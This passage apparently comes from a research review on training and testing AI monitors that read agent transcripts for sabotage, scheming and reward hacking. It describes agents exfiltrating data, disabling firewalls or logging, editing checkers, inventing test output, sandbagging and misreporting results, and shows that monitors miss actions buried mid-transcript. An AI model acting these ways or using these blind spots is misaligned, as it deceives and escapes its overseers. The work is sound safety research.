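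But the formula doesn't always predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the gap was still 0.4. Another study in the review found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which may be unusually tolerant of wrong labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that much of the test was already in the Qwen model's training data. Developers who train a different model shouldn't count on the same tolerance.

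### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often the checker is wrong can adjust the reward to compensate. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Cai and colleagues subtract 0.1 from each reward and divide by 0.7, the difference between the checker's acceptance rates for right answers (80%) and wrong ones (10%). This turns a reward of 1 into 1.29 and a reward of 0 into −0.14. A right answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong answer earns 0, as with a perfect checker. Their second method needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which they estimated by having a small model re-examine a random sample of the rejected answers.

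The correction has to come after GRPO compares the rewards within a group, because GRPO's rescaling would otherwise cancel it. If a reviewer has the same error rate on every transcript, the correction changes little. It makes each step larger, including steps in the wrong direction.

Correction helped most when the errors were frequent and uneven. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on how the model formatted them. Training without a correction lowered the model's average score on six maths tests from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The gains were smaller with an ordinary rule-based checker, at 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

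Such formulas can't repair a whole category of wrong labels, because they rely on an average error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct maths answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' second correction didn't help, even with the true error rates, and only checking the answers again worked. A model's labels for transcripts are likely to contain errors of this kind.

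### Why a low error rate can still ruin training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced errors one at a time. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always check these sums, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy while a faulty checker set the reward. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

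Random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final score, even when the checker rejected half of the right answers. Consistently rejecting right answers also caused only a delay if the model could find a way round the rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

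Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything the model wrote, so nearly every answer earned the same reward and progress stopped. The two keywords in the table had such different effects because answers that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, whereas the model used the word "python" by writing a program it couldn't run and then making up the result.

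The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much its errors harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. But the trained models were less accurate, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

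A reviewer scored against a fixed label can't earn reward by including a special phrase, because the program checks only the verdict and the command numbers. The reviewer also can't choose which transcripts it reads. The damage from a mislabelled category should therefore be limited to that category and transcripts that resemble it. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy falls gradually, or hardly at all, when errors are tied to particular questions and the model can't trigger them elsewhere. Rewards for quoted evidence are easier to exploit, because the reviewer chooses what to quote.

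### When a cheap judge is good enough

If the kind of error matters more than the error rate, more accurate rewards won't always train a better model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using medical, legal and financial questions where a judge model marks each answer against a list of criteria. They used 12 judges to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each judge agreed with three expensive reference models, which also scored the trained models.

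The judge Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than the reference models. Models trained with it scored on average only 1 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. But agreement with the reference models didn't reliably identify good judges. On the harder medical questions, Gemma and the untrained Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best models, while training a copy of Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 8B as the judge made the copy worse. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, had an F1 of 0.54 and left the smallest model well below its starting point.

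Plesner and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure chance variation, so the small differences between judges may be due to chance. They also did not test whether the trained models had learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

Some of the disagreement in this literature arises because the studies used different kinds of error. Researchers who call imperfect rewards good enough mostly used random errors, while Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data destructive, used errors that matched the model's own. Other disagreements remain. Egashira and colleagues found that random errors delayed learning without lowering the final score, but several studies in the review found a lower final score, especially with a fixed training budget or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Researchers also give conflicting advice about whether to choose the checker that accepts the fewest wrong answers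 or the one with the largest overall gap.

### Errors that training can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, detect a mislabelled category from the training record. They compare a checker that makes no mistakes with one that gives exactly the same rewards but is sometimes wrong to give them. Every prompt, answer, reward and update is the same in both cases, so no monitor can use the record to distinguish them, however detailed it is. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrongly rewarded answers without also reducing correct ones.

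Audits resolve the deadlock by supplying true labels for some rewarded answers. Moya and colleagues use those labels to adjust training. In a test with a language model, this made wrongly rewarded answers less common and correct ones more common.

For a transcript reviewer, this affects which transcripts people should audit. If every case of selective reporting is labelled "clean" and the reviewer has learned to pass them, its verdicts will match the labels, and people who check only the disagreements will never see these transcripts. They also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that were labelled clean and that the reviewer passed. In the earlier example, with 30 unnoticed cases among 500 presumed-clean transcripts, a sample of 100 would contain about six. The reviewer's flags from before training are also useful, because it hadn't yet learned to ignore that kind of misbehaviour.

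Audited transcripts can also go back into training. Egashira and colleagues tried switching from the faulty checker to the correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker every tenth step kept models improving when they would otherwise have stopped, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step.

### When all eight reviews earn the same reward

GRPO needs a group with both right and wrong reviews. If each review has probability p of being right, a group of eight contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

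| Chance that a review is right | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

When the reviewer is right 95% of the time, it learns nothing from two-thirds of the groups, although each group requires eight readings of a transcript that may be a million characters long. Larger groups don't save compute. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong reviews 28% of the time, but two groups of eight use the same number of reviews and are about as likely to give a useful comparison.

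A plant that the reviewer catches half the time at the start of training may become trivial a few hundred steps later. The developer can therefore have the current reviewer read each transcript several times and keep those where it catches the plant only some of the time. Similarly, CriticGPT's contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed.

Choosing the hardest plants also selects for wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plants are harmless and the reviewer rightly passes them, but it also passes 50 of the 950 real ones. If the developer trains only on the 100 plants that the reviewer passes, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 50%, and the average reward gap falls to zero. The developer can't distinguish a well-hidden plant from a harmless one by its low success rate alone, so they should check these plants first, by replay where possible.

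### Training the injector to find the right difficulty

A developer can train the injector by rewarding it for plants of the right difficulty, instead of selecting plants afterwards. The best-tested examples come from code repair, where one model adds a bug and another tries to fix it.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one 32-billion-parameter model as both bug injector and solver. The injector explores a real software project, works out how to run the tests, breaks some of the code and weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver sees the test requirements that the injector removed and tries to repair the project.

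Before the solver starts, the software checks each bug by running it. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, some must fail once the bug is in place, and weakening the tests must hide at least some of those failures. The software also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file did not contribute to the bug, and the software rejects the whole attempt. This file-by-file check is a useful model for checking plants made of several commands, some of which may be harmless.

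The injector's reward is −1 if the bug fails these checks. Otherwise it depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s in between.

| Successful repairs out of eight | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.80 |

The reward is highest when exactly one of eight attempts succeeds, but aiming for that is risky, because all eight attempts will fail about a third of the time on a bug with a true success rate of one in eight. Wei and colleagues put the best target at a success rate of about 20%, and working through the formula gives 26%. At either rate, more than 80% of groups contain both successes and failures.

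The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software-repair tasks. It stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with tests and problem descriptions based on human work. The difficulty reward contributed little to this, since the model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues gave the injector a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't. They suspect that a success rate measured over eight attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn what makes a bug hard.

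The injector's instructions and a supply of fresh bugs mattered more. An injector told only to add bugs made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from these. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements worked better. A solver trained only on saved bugs from earlier runs also did worse than one whose injector kept changing along with it. A developer who wants harder plants for a transcript reviewer could therefore improve the instructions and regularly generate new batches before trying to train the injector on success rates.

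### How an injector drifts towards artificial faults

Rewarding an injector for difficulty doesn't encourage it to make realistic bugs. Wei and colleagues describe two ways it could earn its reward while the solver learns nothing useful. It could add code that fails at random and make the project so unreadable that the solver can't find that code. Or it could keep making one narrow kind of problem and adjusting its difficulty, like a maths teacher who sets longer and longer multiplications. They recommend starting from a large and varied collection of real projects, and stopping before the injector moves far from its original instructions.

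An even easier option for a transcript injector is to plant something so ambiguous that reviewers split evenly over whether it is misbehaviour, such as an unexplained change to a default setting. The split would give the injector a high reward for difficulty, and the reviewer would learn to reproduce an arbitrary label. In code repair, the tests show that something is broken, but ambiguous plants in transcripts need a separate check of whether the action broke a rule or misrepresented a result.

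Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) observed drift in practice in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as both injector and fixer on 900 short Python tasks. The injector earned 1 if the share of successful repairs fell within a chosen middle range, lost reward if all or none succeeded, and got −1 for an invalid bug. As intended, the bugs became harder and the fixer got better at repairing them. Its performance on bugs from other sources rose, then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited.

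Their remedy, which they call anchoring, uses a set of 900 reference bugs in two ways. During training, the fixer sometimes gets a reference bug instead of a generated one. The injector also earns a bonus if its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent edits did on average. A separate model measures resemblance by turning each edit into a list of numbers, with similar edits getting similar lists.

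The average repair rate over four sources of bugs was 25.8% before training, 29.1% with ordinary self-play and 36.1% with anchoring. Adding reference bugs to the fixer's training gave only 29.5% on its own, and the resemblance bonus alone gave 30.9%, so the two work much better together. Even 50 reference bugs improved the results.

| Reference bugs used | Written by people | Model code edited by people | Mistakes by Qwen-7B | Mistakes by gpt-oss-20b |
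|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary self-play) | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Only those involving people | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Only models' mistakes | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to misbehaviour that nobody planted, because their bugs are mistakes that models made while trying to solve the task. People added the bugs in the first column on purpose. Anchoring to all four sources more than doubled the repair rate for Qwen-7B's mistakes. But with only 127 tasks per source, a difference of a few points between rows could be chance.

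A requirement of fifty reference examples is encouraging for transcript reviewers, because METR's collection of 103 natural reward hacks could supply them. But Choi and colleagues compared small edits made to single functions. A misbehaving command can look ordinary until someone reads the task's instructions, so comparing commands alone could favour plants that resemble real misbehaviour but do nothing wrong. The developer would also have to keep the reference examples separate from the natural cases used for testing.

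### Setting the difficulty by hand

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) control difficulty without training the injector. Their injector receives a working machine-learning project and instructions on how many files, lines and separate blocks of code to change. The software accepts the changed project only if it crashes or its score falls clearly below the normal variation between runs. They made 6,674 broken versions from 222 projects.

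An injection with many edits may include some that do nothing, which Wu and colleagues call decoys. To find them, a program undoes the edits one after another until the original score returns, then applies each edit alone to the working project and measures the effect. Grading uses only the edits that caused harm, so the solver doesn't lose reward for leaving a harmless one in place.

Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of successful repairs, then used GRPO in three stages with 1 to 5, 10 to 12 and 30 to 34 changed blocks. For comparison, they trained other versions on only the easiest or only the hardest tasks. The table shows how many of 22 new projects each model repaired completely.

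| Training | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples only, no GRPO | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy tasks only | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard tasks only | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All three stages | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The mixed curriculum was best or joint best at every level, although a difference of one or two projects means little. It also raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software problems, from 24.3% to 33.0%. Training on only easy tasks lowered the rate to 17.0%, and training on only hard tasks lowered it to 22.0%. The versions differed in their training examples as well as in difficulty, so variety may explain part of the mixed curriculum's advantage.

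Partial credit probably made the hard stage possible. If only a complete repair earned a reward, all eight attempts at fixing more than 30 changes would almost always earn zero. Wu and colleagues also rewarded the share of bugs fixed and the improvement in the project's score, so the attempts could earn different amounts. The F1 reward similarly gives a reviewer partial credit when a transcript contains several planted commands.

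However, the number of plants is a poor way to set the difficulty of a reviewer's verdict. Ten bugs are harder to repair than one, but a transcript with ten planted commands is easier to flag because the reviewer only has to notice one of them. A developer could instead vary the length of the transcript, the size of the effect or how plausible the command looks. In BuggyMLE, solvers least often fixed the bugs that a model judge rated most realistic. Many of these bugs were choices that looked reasonable but were wrong for the dataset, such as discarding too many negative examples from the training data.

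## How reviewers built on planted data do on other misbehaviour

A reviewer trained on planted cases like the edited test set-up in the date-parser run may later see misbehaviour that differs from them in three ways. It may be of a new type, such as selective reporting of results. It may occur in a new environment, such as a cloud server where an agent switches off the logging. It may also be natural, meaning that no injector or secret instruction produced it.

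Most published tests change the type of misbehaviour or the environment, but still use agents that were told to misbehave. A reviewer could do well on them by recognising how agents act under a secret instruction, which may differ from how they act when they cheat on their own. Belenky and colleagues' test of a small detector on unfamiliar tasks has this weakness, because every hack in it came from an agent instructed to hack.

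### New types

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to recognise hard-to-collect types of misbehaviour from types that are easy to construct. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B to reproduce the correct labels for 153,581 examples. Most of the examples are single answers or pieces of code, not agent transcripts. The hardest type in their test is specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task or its evaluation.

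Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure examples that the model missed from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the same model then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on the full set of examples also raised the share of specification gaming that the model missed, from 49% before any training to 70%, and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

The model trained on bias and sycophancy had the opposite problem and flagged most benign answers. In both cases, training seems to have changed how readily the model flags unfamiliar material without making it better at telling good from bad. These models are small, and a larger one might keep more of what it had learned before this training.

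### Writing transcripts from a definition

Storf and colleagues tuned reviewers to detect scheming using only invented transcripts, then tested them on agents working in real software. They define scheming as actively deceiving people about one's actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals, so an agent that makes a harmful mistake or openly refuses its task isn't scheming. They call this definition a "constitution" and built two systems, STRIDE and Gloom, to generate transcripts from it.

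STRIDE has Gemini 2.5 Pro write the whole transcript, including the outputs of the agent's tools, in a single response. Each transcript starts from a scenario that combines one of 77 settings, one of 376 user requests and, for half the transcripts, one of 73 secret goals. Claude Sonnet 4 then judges whether the transcript came from a real agent, and sends it back with comments if it scores below 7 out of 10. Most transcripts pass within three or four rounds. At first, the judge often described the misbehaviour itself as unrealistic and the writer removed it, so Storf and colleagues had to tell both models to leave the secret goal unchanged.

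In one STRIDE transcript, a user asks an agent to test two models on a new set of safety questions. The agent finds that 58 of the 1,250 entries repeat an earlier question. It removes the duplicates but always keeps the version marked as easier, which makes both models look safer. In its report, the agent describes this as an improvement in data quality.

Gloom builds a transcript turn by turn. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent, sometimes with a secret goal, and another plays the computer and makes up a reply to each command. Gloom also plans several behaviours for each scenario. In some, the agent can be honest but clumsy or mistaken, so that the reviewer can't treat every error as a sign of scheming. In one example, an agent speeds up a bank's database but also installs a job that sends customers' social security numbers to an outside address every 15 minutes.

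Both systems use a model to discard transcripts in which the agent didn't carry out the plan. This model is given the plan, so it only has to check whether the agent followed it. A filter without the plan would discard the cases it failed to recognise, and the training set would lose the examples that reviewers find hard.

Storf and colleagues kept 1,000 transcripts each from STRIDE and Gloom, half of them containing scheming. The median transcript has about 4,500 tokens for STRIDE and about 21,800 for Gloom. In a preliminary study, using larger sets hardly changed which prompts performed best.

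### Choosing a prompt

In their main experiments, Storf and colleagues changed the reviewer's instructions but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They tried three levels of effort.

At the lightest level of prompt tuning, the researchers tested 15 prompts with each of three models and kept the best combination. Models had written 12 of the prompts and the researchers had written the other three. At the next level, the researchers refined the prompt by hand. In each of up to three rounds, they looked at the reviewer's mistakes, wrote five new versions of the prompt and kept the best. At the heaviest level, optimisation software rewrote the prompt.

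The test set contains 7,500 transcripts, 1,500 from each of five settings in ControlArena, a collection of environments from the UK AI Security Institute in which agents run real commands. In half the runs, the agent had a secret side task, such as running a malicious script or adding a hidden administrator account. A program then checked whether the agent had succeeded, for example by running a monitoring function that the agent was supposed to disable.

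The score is a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 20%. Storf and colleagues rescaled it so that a perfect reviewer scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1.

| How they chose the prompt | Transcripts used for tuning | Partial AUROC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 15 prompts and three models | Gloom | 0.853 |
| Best of 15 prompts and three models | STRIDE | 0.866 |
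| One-line prompt, refined by hand | Gloom | 0.895 |
| Best of several prompts and models, then one round by hand | 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts | 0.81 |

The prompts that did best on synthetic transcripts generally did well on the test set too, so the synthetic transcripts captured something about sabotage in real environments. Refining a poor prompt by hand also improved its test score. But when Storf and colleagues started from one of the best prompts, further refinement usually left the test score unchanged or lowered it. The one clear exception was a hand-refined prompt tuned on STRIDE.

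The researchers attribute the losses to overfitting, in which tuning picks up quirks of the training transcripts that don't appear elsewhere. Prompts are also hard to adjust narrowly. An instruction to be more suspicious of deleted files may fix one missed case, but it makes the reviewer more suspicious of every agent that deletes a file. The researchers often caused one kind of mistake while fixing another.

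Tuning on transcripts from ControlArena itself worked no better than tuning on synthetic ones (last row of the table), which suggests that the gap between synthetic and real environments isn't the main limit on performance. The experiment was small and covered only some of the five settings.

### What the sabotage test leaves out

The environments in the test set and many of the side tasks were new to the reviewer, but every scheming agent was following an instruction, so none of the misbehaviour arose naturally.

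The test also leaves out failed sabotage. About 49% of the agents with a side task didn't complete it, and Storf and colleagues removed those runs because they couldn't tell a failed attempt from a refusal. A reviewer could therefore score well on the test and still miss failed attempts, as did the detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained only on successful hacks.

A third gap is that the runs without a side task, which make up the clean half, are only presumed clean. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* (2025), a forerunner of this study, found natural misbehaviour in such runs. On command-line tasks from the collection that Storf and colleagues later used, some agents with no sabotage instruction created fake software packages to make tests pass, or wrote code that handled only the tested inputs. Any similar runs in the later test set are wrongly labelled clean.

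The forerunner also tuned only prompts. Its training transcripts came from four ControlArena settings in which agents built on three models followed instructions to sabotage their work. The researchers compared nine prompts, combined the best parts of three into a new one, and tried the new prompt and those three with three models. They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro with the combined prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the training transcripts and 0.939 on a test set of software-repair runs from SWE-bench, in which agents had been prompted to hack their reward. Half the transcripts in each set were honest, and the write-up doesn't give the number of transcripts.

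This test changed the type of misbehaviour from sabotage to reward hacking and the environment from ControlArena to SWE-bench, and the AUROC fell by only 0.054. That is encouraging, but the researchers reported a SWE-bench score only for the winning combination, so we can't tell whether an untuned prompt would have done just as well.

The researchers also nearly had a test set of natural, unplanted misbehaviour. Supposedly honest agents on SWE-bench invented test output after real tests had failed, and ran only the tests that passed and claimed success. But when review showed that a run's original label was wrong, the researchers left the run out instead of relabelling it. They acknowledge this may bias the data against natural examples.

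### Training the weights

Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* (2025) summarises an early fine-tuning result and describes SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of 17 task pairs, each with an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The best untuned reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on "a small set of security transcripts" brought it close to stronger untuned models, and in some cases past them.

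The summary doesn't give the number of training transcripts or say which tasks were in the test. If the model trained and tested on the same 17 pairs, it may have learned what those secret tasks look like. The result shows that a few examples can make a weaker model competitive, but it isn't evidence of transfer.

Storf and colleagues ran a clearer test as a side experiment. They fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on the 2,000 STRIDE and Gloom transcripts and tested it on about 6,700 ControlArena transcripts that were short enough for their set-up. SHADE-Arena was one of the five settings, and none of its transcripts were in the training data. The table gives partial AUROC.

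| Test setting | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Office and banking assistant | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Changes to a model's own evaluation code | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

Fine-tuning helped most where the untuned model was weakest, but choosing a better prompt helped about as much. Over the whole test set, the fine-tuned model scored 0.907, and the difference between its score and the best prompt's was well within the margin of error. The SHADE-Arena figures are probably too high for every version, because the length limit removed 45% of its transcripts.

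The way the training went suggests that the model had little to learn. Its score on held-back synthetic transcripts peaked after only 20 updates of 32 transcripts each. With faster training, the score rose briefly and then fell sharply. The model began to answer almost only with the two training labels, 1 for a clean transcript and 10 for a scheming one, so it could no longer rank one suspicious transcript above another. Storf and colleagues tried only simple methods on one model, and warn that more thorough training might do better.

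### A test on natural misbehaviour

Quan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on natural cases, although that wasn't the main purpose of their study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of their six collections at a time, using 2,354 to 3,911 training examples, and tested it on the sixth. The results varied widely depending on which collection was left out.

Three of the collections are new here. *School of Reward Hacks* has short writing and coding tasks, each with a measure that is easy to game. *Realistic Reward Hacks* has code problems and literary questions. *Reward Hacking Prompts* has 50 computing problems whose grader reads the expected answers from a visible file. The hacks in all three came from a model prompted to produce them.

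The sixth collection, *Countdown-Code*, contains natural misbehaviour, meaning nobody told the model to cheat. OpenAI's o4-mini had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could also edit the program that checked its answer. In 167 of the 334 examples, it removed the line that checked which numbers it had used.

| Collection left out of training | Source of the misbehaviour | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
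|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | Natural | 0.969 | 0.999 | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| MALT | Mostly instructed sabotage | 0.881 | 0.937 | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| TRACE | Transcripts written by a model | 0.716 | 0.742 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| *Realistic Reward Hacks* | Prompted | 0.745 | 0.984 | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| *Reward Hacking Prompts* | Prompted | 0.977 | 0.982 | 93.0% | 82.7% |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Prompted | 0.869 | 0.729 | 76.7% | 63.1% |

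The *Countdown-Code* result is encouraging because the training examples were almost all prompted or invented, while the test used natural ones. But the test is easy. All the hacks remove the same check, and the untrained model already ranked them almost perfectly. Two inexpensive models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, classified at least 99% of these examples correctly without training.

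The gain on MALT is evidence about how reviewers do in a new environment and on a new type of misbehaviour, but hardly any about natural misbehaviour. MALT includes METR's natural reward hacks, but Quan and colleagues put 407 of their 419 MALT examples in the category "deception", which they use for METR's sabotage runs and for clean runs matched to them. About 193 of the 419 contain misbehaviour, so at least 181 of those must be sabotage that METR told the agent to commit.

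Truncation may explain the poor result on TRACE. Quan and colleagues cut each input to 4,096 tokens by removing the middle. Judging by their counts of shortened training examples, this affected nearly every TRACE transcript and about three-quarters of those from MALT. In many of them, the model may never have seen the hack because it was in the removed part.

Training also made the model overconfident, so its stated confidence became less reliable. Its average penalty under the logarithmic score, which is large for confident mistakes, rose from 0.55 to 1.37, and on TRACE it rose from 0.82 to 3.71.

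The drop on *School of Reward Hacks* is the most worrying result in the table, because these tasks resemble some of the training examples. One possible reason for the drop is that *School of Reward Hacks* pairs most of its hacks with an honest answer to the same request. More than half of the training examples in that run came from *Realistic Reward Hacks*, which has no such pairs, so the model could have learned to separate hacked from clean examples there by differences unrelated to hacking.

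Quan and colleagues then tried GRPO on this difficult case. The model reasoned about each example and gave a probability of reward hacking, which a program graded with the Brier score. Like the full method, this computes the reward from a hidden label, but it was done on a small scale, and only about three in ten of the examples were agent transcripts. On *School of Reward Hacks*, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.879, which could be due to chance.

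Some of that small gain may have come from the model giving more readable answers. It gave a readable probability for only 61% of the test examples before training, often because it ran out of space while reasoning, and for 68% afterwards. The researchers scored every unreadable answer as 50%, so finishing more answers could raise the model's AUROC even if its judgement didn't improve.

Training on one format can also make the model worse at detecting misbehaviour in others. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, the model reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new questions of that kind, but its AUROC on free-form answers and transcripts fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

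### General skill or better settings

These results may mean that reviewers learn from planted data to recognise misbehaviour in general. Or they may already have been able to recognise it, and the planted data mostly helped them learn which actions count, what form the answer should take and where to set the threshold.

Moving the threshold changes accuracy but not AUROC, so comparing the two helps show whether a reviewer got better at separating hacked from clean examples or only gained a better threshold. On *Countdown-Code*, the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.969 and an accuracy of 76%. If the scores of hacked and clean examples followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to an accuracy of about 91% at the best threshold. Most of the improvement to 96.7% could therefore have come from a better threshold, which a developer can set using a small labelled sample.

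On *Realistic Reward Hacks*, the untrained model did poorly because it ranked the examples badly, not because its threshold was wrong. Training on other collections raised its AUROC by 0.24. Either the model learned something about hacking that carried over, or the collections share clues unrelated to hacking. The fall on *School of Reward Hacks* makes it hard to be confident in the first explanation.

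In large models, training seems to draw out an ability the model already has. Storf and colleagues got similar results from a new prompt and from training on 2,000 transcripts, and a prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks. The answer format made an even bigger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial AUROC on synthetic transcripts was about 0.27 when it answered yes or no and 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no answer allows only one threshold, so a developer can't raise it when the reviewer gives too many false alarms.

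Planted data is still useful for large models, because a developer needs known answers to find out which prompt, format and threshold work. These results suggest starting with a few hundred or a thousand planted examples and varied prompts, and training the weights only if a performance gap remains. Training can help small models more, but it can also hurt them more on types of misbehaviour that the planted examples don't cover.

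A fair test would compare a trained reviewer with an untrained one that has the best available prompt and the same answer format. The developer would set both to the same false positive rate on the same clean transcripts and count how many natural cases each catches. The results would be imprecise because few natural cases are available. HackBench, the collection by Li and colleagues, has 41. If a reviewer caught 60% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 75%. Adding METR's 103 natural reward hacks would narrow it to between 52% and 68%. The test could then detect a large benefit from training but could easily miss a small one.

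## Long transcripts, expert sabotage and agents that adapt

A reviewer that does well on a few dozen natural cases may do much worse in daily use. Agents often produce far longer transcripts than those in most tests, and a skilled saboteur can hide flaws that experts fail to find. Agents may also change their behaviour if a reviewer's flags affect their training. Training sets with planted misbehaviour rarely prepare a reviewer for these conditions.

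### The same action in a longer transcript

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but earlier tests of reviewers rarely went beyond 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) measured the effect of length by adding harmless work around the same misbehaviour.

For an obvious case, the researchers took a clean Claude Code transcript and attached a harmful action to one of its commands, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. For a subtler case, they joined clean transcripts to ones in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review its own agents. The researchers adjusted the wording of the instructions for each model so that it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

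When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before the firewall cases, the models missed them 2 to 30 times more often. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less, so the largest increases can occur in reviewers that catch nearly every case in short transcripts. Even the obvious actions became much harder to find, and none of the three models caught all of them in the long transcripts.

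Position also mattered, and models were worst at finding actions in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall case and 100,000 after it, a reviewer without extended reasoning caught it only 5% of the time. The detection rate of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. All three models now have successors, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But the test covered only misbehaviour confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and misbehaviour spread over hundreds of commands could be harder to catch.

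### Reminders, repeated checks and chunks

Martin and Roger inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call. This helped with the obvious actions but not with the firewall cases with 300,000 tokens on either side. A reminder may keep a reviewer from missing a blatant action, but it doesn't make a subtle one easier to judge.

They also had the reviewer check the transcript at several points, each time reading everything up to that point, so that a harmful action would be near the end of the text in at least one check. More frequent checks caught more but required more reading. Checking an 800,000-token transcript after every 100,000 tokens means reading 3.6 million tokens, 4.5 times as many as reading it once.

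Splitting the transcript into chunks avoids most of that cost because the reviewer reads each part only once. In a small experiment on 553 of METR's MALT transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini gave a suspicion score to each whole transcript and, separately, to each chunk of 20 messages. The chunked method used the highest chunk score as the transcript's score. No transcript was longer than 150,000 tokens, well below the model's limit of one million.

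Of the cases that the single reading had missed, reading in chunks caught about 93% of the deliberately incomplete solutions, about 86% of the imitations of a weaker model and about 45% of the refusals. It added little for sabotage, and it raised no false alarms on the 293 clean transcripts. Better reading doesn't help if the reviewer sees the behaviour but considers it harmless. Neither method caught any of the 17 runs in which an agent gave up early, or any of the 53 in which METR had told the agent to reason about unnecessary parts of the task.

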